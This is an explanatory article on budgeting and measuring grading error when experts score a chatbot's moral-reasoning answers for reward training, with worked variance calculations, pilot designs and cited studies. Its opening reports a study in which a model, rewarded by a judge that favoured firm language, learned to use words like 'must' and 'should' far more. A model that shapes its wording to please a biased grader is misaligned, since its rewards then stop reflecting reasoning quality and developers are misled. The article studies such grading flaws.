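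| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Of the language features that De Kuthy, Meurers and colleagues tracked, the rewards most favored words such as "must" and "should", and the model used them much more after training. Its judge seems to have preferred arguments with firm language, and its agreement with human raters had not revealed this.

The fall in accuracy on the fables was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.8 points, and the study used one small model. It also didn't test a more accurate judge, so it can't show how much of the fall came from grading errors. To find out, researchers could train copies of one model on the same dilemmas, adding random errors to one copy's rewards and a consistent preference to another's. Philosophers who didn't help write the rubrics could then grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

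## How to set a noise budget for expert grading

A noise budget is the total grading error a developer will accept, divided among the sources of error. A developer can set one before paying for any grades. The procedure below comes from measurement theory, and no AI developer is publicly known to use it for expert grades of moral reasoning. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends much the same steps when language models do the grading. The closest published work by a developer is Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which presents a study of how many raters a benchmark needs. That study uses simulation rather than generalizability theory.

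The procedure has six steps:

1. State the decision that the grades will serve.
2. Choose the coefficient that fits the decision, and set a target for it.
3. Run a pilot in which several experts grade the same answers twice.
4. Estimate the variance components.
5. Project how reliable each affordable design would be.
6. Keep part of the budget for drift checks.

### From a decision to an error limit

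Suppose a company wants to reward its chatbot for the best of several answers to the woman's question about her father. If the same experts grade all the answers, the company needs the generalizability coefficient. If it wants to block every answer that scores below 3, or if different experts grade different answers, it needs the dependability coefficient.

A target for the coefficient sets a limit on error variance:

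allowed error = σ²(a) × (1 − target) / target

The variances in this example are made up. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance is 0.40 for answers, 0.10 for grader severity, 0.20 for stable disagreement about particular answers, and 0.30 for the residual, which is what would change if the same expert graded again. For a target reliability of 0.80, the error variance can be at most 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.10. One grading has a relative error variance of 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, five times the limit.

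A target of 0.80 is only a convention. Case's standard of 0.90 for bar exams would cut the allowed error to 0.044 and require 12 experts per answer.

### What the pilot has to measure

Developers often collect only one judgment per comparison, so they cannot estimate grading error. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four judgments of each pair of answers but kept only one at random to imitate typical data collection. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest using three to five graders per answer in a pilot.

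Suppose five experts each grade 60 answers, then grade them again several weeks later. That makes 600 gradings, or 100 hours of work at ten minutes each. The company can get three of the components from two covariances and a variance:

| Quantity from the pilot | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance between two experts' scores | Answers | 0.40 |
| Covariance between one expert's first and second scores | Answers + stable disagreement | 0.60 |
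| Variance of one expert's scores | Answers + stable disagreement + residual | 0.90 |

Subtracting each row from the next gives 0.20 for stable disagreement and 0.30 for the residual. The differences between the experts' average scores give an estimate of severity, but with only five experts it is very imprecise. An estimate of 0.10 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.83, so reaching a dependability coefficient of 0.80 could take anywhere from 6 to 14 experts.

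The pilot should use several answers to each question from the chatbot the company is about to train, because those are what the experts will have to tell apart. The company also needs to repeat the pilot as the chatbot improves. If the variance between answers fell to 0.20 and the errors stayed the same, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take ten experts instead of five. Inel, Draws and Aroyo note in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that data collection for AI is still typically a one-off exercise.

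### Projecting the designs

Relative error is 0.20 divided by the number of experts, plus 0.30 divided by the total number of gradings. Absolute error adds 0.10 divided by the number of experts.

| Design for each answer | Gradings | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, once | 1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| One expert, three times | 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Three experts, once each | 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
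| Five experts, once each | 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Six experts, once each | 6 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Even unlimited regrading by one expert would raise the generalizability coefficient only to 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, because the scores would still reflect that expert's tastes. The company therefore needs five experts to rank answers and six to use the scores at face value.

### If the stable disagreement is legitimate

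The company might decide that the 0.20 reflects reasonable differences in values and should not count as error. One expert's scores then have a reliability of (0.40 + 0.20) / 0.90 = 0.67 after one grading and 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 after two. The company now needs two gradings per answer, instead of five, to reach the same target.

Having one expert grade twice is cheaper than using five experts, but it lets the company say only that the scores capture what that expert thinks. Two experts' settled views would correlate at 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, so replacing the philosopher with the ethicist would change many of the rewards. With five experts, the company can say that other acceptable experts would rank the answers in much the same way.

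A fixed panel falls between these designs. If the company always uses the same three experts and wants to know only their average view, one grading each gives:

(0.40 + 0.20/3) / (0.40 + 0.20/3 + 0.30/3) = 0.82

As with Brennan's fixed essay prompts, the higher figure applies only to that panel.

### Paying for drift checks

Suppose the company can afford 1,000 gradings from five experts and reserves 100 of them for regrading old answers, 20 per expert. The difference between an expert's first and second scores for an answer has a variance of 2 × 0.30 = 0.60. The standard error is therefore √(0.60/20) = 0.17 points for the estimate of one expert's drift and √(0.60/100) = 0.08 points for the estimate of the whole panel's drift.

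These checks would probably reveal that the panel as a whole had become 0.3 points stricter, but they would miss the same change in a single expert more often than not. An 80% chance of detecting it would require that expert to regrade a little over 50 answers. A company that can't afford this for everyone could check the whole panel routinely and have any expert whose scores look unusual regrade more old answers.

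### Why similar answers are hard to tell apart

A coefficient of 0.80 may be much too optimistic for training, because reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question, and those answers may be very similar. Answers A and B differ sharply, but a chatbot that answers the woman's question eight times may produce eight variations on Answer A.

Suppose that 0.30 of the 0.40 lies between questions, because the chatbot handles some dilemmas better than others. Only 0.10 then separates answers to the same question. Subtracting one answer's score from another's removes the quality they share, but each score keeps its own error. For n experts who each grade both answers:

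reliability of the difference = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50/n)

| Experts who grade both answers | Reliability of each score | Reliability of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The company would need 20 experts to make the difference between two scores as reliable as five experts make each score. That estimate is somewhat high, because an expert who dislikes one variation on Answer A will probably dislike the others too, and subtracting the scores also removes that shared dislike. If three-quarters of the stable disagreement cancelled this way, the company would need 14 experts.

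Professional translators can disagree widely when they compare translations of the same document. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents. When two raters ranked the different translations of one document, their rankings had an average Kendall correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers pooled all the documents that both raters had graded, the correlations between the raters' rankings of the translation systems rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Pooling therefore helps a developer choose between systems, but it doesn't help when each answer needs its own reward.

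### Who should grade a training group

As the group that the philosopher and the ethicist split between them showed, severity cancels in training only when one expert grades the whole group. A short calculation gives the size of the error from splitting it. Write the expert's score for answer i as the answer's quality, plus the expert's leniency, plus all other error:

X(i) = q(i) + s + e(i)

Group-relative training subtracts the group average, which contains the same s:

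X(i) − average X = [q(i) − average q] + [e(i) − average e]

If two experts instead grade four of the eight answers each, the group average contains (s₁ + s₂)/2. Subtracting it leaves an extra (s₁ − s₂)/2 in the first expert's scores and takes the same amount from the second expert's. With a severity variance of 0.10, two experts typically differ by √0.20 = 0.45 points, which shifts the two sets of scores 0.22 points in opposite directions. That is a large error when the quality of answers to the same question typically varies by only √0.10 = 0.32 points.

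Riley and colleagues tested a similar rule by simulating thousands of studies from their translators' ratings. They measured how often repeating a study would preserve every significant difference it had found between systems. Giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this rate for German, compared with assigning translations freely. The only drawback is less flexible scheduling. They only weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread, because it helped most in studies that broke their other rules.

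A drawback of this rule is that if the philosopher grades the whole group, the philosopher's view of promises affects all eight rewards. A company that can afford only one grading per answer should therefore have one expert grade each group but rotate experts across questions, so that no one person's tastes dominate the training data.

### More cases or more experts

A company with a fixed number of gradings must choose between covering more dilemmas and having more experts grade each one. Suppose it has 600 gradings to compare the advice of an old and a new version of its chatbot. Each expert who takes a dilemma grades both versions' answers. Using the same components, and assuming that no expert consistently favors one version:

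| Dilemmas | Experts per dilemma | Typical error of the average difference | Reliability of the difference on one dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.063 points | 0.17 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.073 points | 0.38 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.082 points | 0.50 |

Grading more dilemmas is better for deciding which version to release, while deciding which answer to a particular dilemma to reward benefits more from adding experts. Riley and colleagues' data on translation ratings support using more dilemmas to choose a version, since studies that rated each translation once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many twice.

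The Google study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion because it often measured something else. It simulated two AI models, one deliberately made slightly worse, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference. The simulations drew on five sets of human ratings, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. For toxic comments, detecting the difference took 2,500 ratings when the models were compared with the raters' majority verdicts, and one rating per comment worked best. It took only 1,000 when they were compared with the full spread of opinion, and 120 ratings per comment worked best.

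At 120 ratings per comment, 1,000 ratings cover only about eight comments. That can be enough in a simulation that draws every comment from the same statistical distribution, but eight dilemmas could easily leave out confidentiality, consent or end-of-life care. Pandita and colleagues had not tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings because their laboratory could not afford to collect them.

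The simulations also treated ratings of different items as independent, although real raters carry their habits from one item to the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this for the toxic comments, which the same raters had graded in batches of 20. The correction raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

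Adding cases can't help if raters disagree about the systems themselves. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. Using an ordinary analysis, they found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When they treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the differences was significant. Leaving out each rater in turn changed the top-rated model two times out of three.

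The study estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.34 for the models' average scores and projected that reaching 0.80 would take 27 raters. With only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough to reach it. The estimate of 27 may be too optimistic, because the raters' disagreement about the models was larger than the differences between the models' averages. The standard formula therefore gives a negative variance component for models. Researchers usually set such a component to zero, in which case no number of raters would be enough to reach 0.80.

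Grading moral advice is very different from grading emojis, but the same problem could arise if three experts graded thousands of dilemmas and one of them simply preferred the new version's style. To compare versions, a company can have each dilemma graded once, with the work spread over many experts. For training, it is less clear how best to divide the grading. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work in which labelling more items beats relabelling the same ones when the budget is large enough, but only under particular assumptions about comparisons between two options. In either case, several experts should grade each answer in a random subset, because otherwise the company can't check its error estimates.

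### Pairwise comparison

Asking experts which of two answers is better removes the effect of how harshly each expert grades, and so does having one expert grade every answer in a training group. For a group of eight answers, that expert would need to give eight scores or as many as 28 comparisons.

Schools and exam boards have graded student work by comparing pieces in pairs, a method called comparative judgement. They have typically needed 10 to 14 comparisons per piece for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since each comparison covers two pieces, a company would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 for 100 answers. In the worked example, three experts could reach about the same reliability with 300 scores. These figures are only a rough guide, because the student work and the example's invented answers are not equally hard to grade.

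Comparisons may still be worth using if each one is quick. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher tested how well comparisons and ordinary marks of English essays, from exams that pupils in England take at about 16, predicted the pupils' results on other assessments. The number of judgments behind each score could explain any advantage of comparison. Having several people mark each essay, and adjusting their marks statistically, also made ordinary marking more predictive. The time saved by comparison is probably smaller for long moral answers, because an expert has to read both answers carefully before choosing.

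*Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, discusses two widely used estimates of reliability. Scale separation reliability comes from the statistical model that turns comparisons into scores, and it can be too high when judges apply different standards, as the philosopher and the ethicist do. Split-halves reliability is safer for moral answers. It comes from dividing the judges into two groups and checking whether the groups produce similar scores.

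### Rubrics, anchors and discussion

Experts disagree less when they apply a finer rubric, but some of their disagreement shifts to what the rubric should include. In the earlier calculation, two rubrics that shared half their criteria typically gave the same answer scores 11 points apart. A company can't detect this error by having two experts apply one rubric. It would do better to have them write separate rubrics and average the scores. The main drawback of finer rubrics is time, since one like those in MoReBench requires about 23 verdicts on each answer instead of one score.

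The company can use anchor answers, which every expert grades, to estimate each expert's severity and subtract it from their scores. Each estimate also contains the expert's other errors, so with m anchors the corrected scores still have a severity variance of about 0.50/m. With five anchors this is 0.10, as large as the variance the correction was meant to remove. With 20 anchors it falls to 0.025, which raises the dependability of a single grading from 0.40 to 0.43. If an expert grades 100 other answers, the anchors take up a sixth of the expert's time. The gain is too small to justify that time if severity is the only concern, but the company can also use the same anchors to check for drift.

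Discussion can correct real mistakes, such as an expert overlooking the gas. It also makes reliability harder to measure, because experts who must settle on one score agree by definition. If the score that three experts settle on behaves like the average of their separate scores, its generalizability coefficient is 0.71. If two of them defer to the most confident expert, it is 0.44, the same as for one expert alone. The company could find out which is happening by having a second panel discuss the same answers and comparing the two panels' scores.

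Suppose each grading takes ten minutes and the discussion takes another ten. Three experts who grade and then discuss an answer use an hour of expert time in total. In the same total time, six experts could grade it separately, with a coefficient of 0.83. Discussing every answer is worthwhile only if it corrects enough mistakes to give better results than six separate gradings. Discussion is probably more useful during the pilot, when one conversation about an ambiguous criterion can improve thousands of later grades. Experts should record their own scores before the discussion, so that the company can see how far it moved them.

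### Discarding contested cases

The easiest way to raise agreement is to discard every case on which careful experts disagree, but that is different from checking labels. There is a reasonable argument for being selective. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the training data brought almost no improvement, while adding carefully checked ones brought steady gains. People labelled only a small part of the final data, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.

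Suppose a company has 1,000 dilemmas and keeps only those on which its experts all agree. Each expert, judging independently, has a 95% chance of taking the profession's majority view on the 700 easier dilemmas and a 70% chance on the 300 hard ones.

| Rule | Easier dilemmas kept | Hard dilemmas kept | Hard dilemmas as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 700 | 300 | 30% |
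| Two experts agree | 634 | 174 | 22% |
| Three experts agree | 600 | 111 | 16% |
| Five experts agree | 542 | 51 | 9% |

Under this rule, hiring more experts reduces coverage of hard dilemmas. The company would report perfect agreement in every row except the first, although its experts are no more reliable than before. Some of the agreement is also luck. With two experts, both happened to take the minority view on 27 of the 174 hard dilemmas that remain, and the chatbot would learn that view as if it were settled.

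The woman's question would probably be among the first to be removed. A chatbot trained on the remaining questions would learn from cases where promises and safety rarely conflict, and nobody would have graded how it handles those conflicts.

A company could instead keep the split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains groups of reward models on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, rather than on a single winner. This preserves hard cases but needs at least two judgments for each, and a share based on so few people is very rough. If experts in general are evenly divided, the share in a sample of four has a standard error of 0.25. A company could save money by collecting two judgments on every case and paying for more only when those two differ. However, two experts can agree by chance, as in the 27 dilemmas above.

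### Errors that experts share

A noise budget can't cover an error that all the experts make, such as favoring long answers, because in the pilot the error looks like a real difference between answers.

Partly shared errors reduce the value of each additional grader. If every pair of graders' errors has a correlation of r, then n graders are worth:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent graders

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading language models on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had also labelled. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. By the formula above, that gives an r of about 0.44, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.3 independent ones. Nobody has published an r for moral experts, but it would probably be higher for five philosophers from one department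 than for a panel that also included nurses, clergy and lawyers.

A more varied panel of experts will usually disagree more, so the company's reliability figures may fall even as the average score gets closer to what the company wants to measure. Testing for one shared error doesn't rule out others. For example, a test for length bias won't reveal that all the experts dislike care homes.
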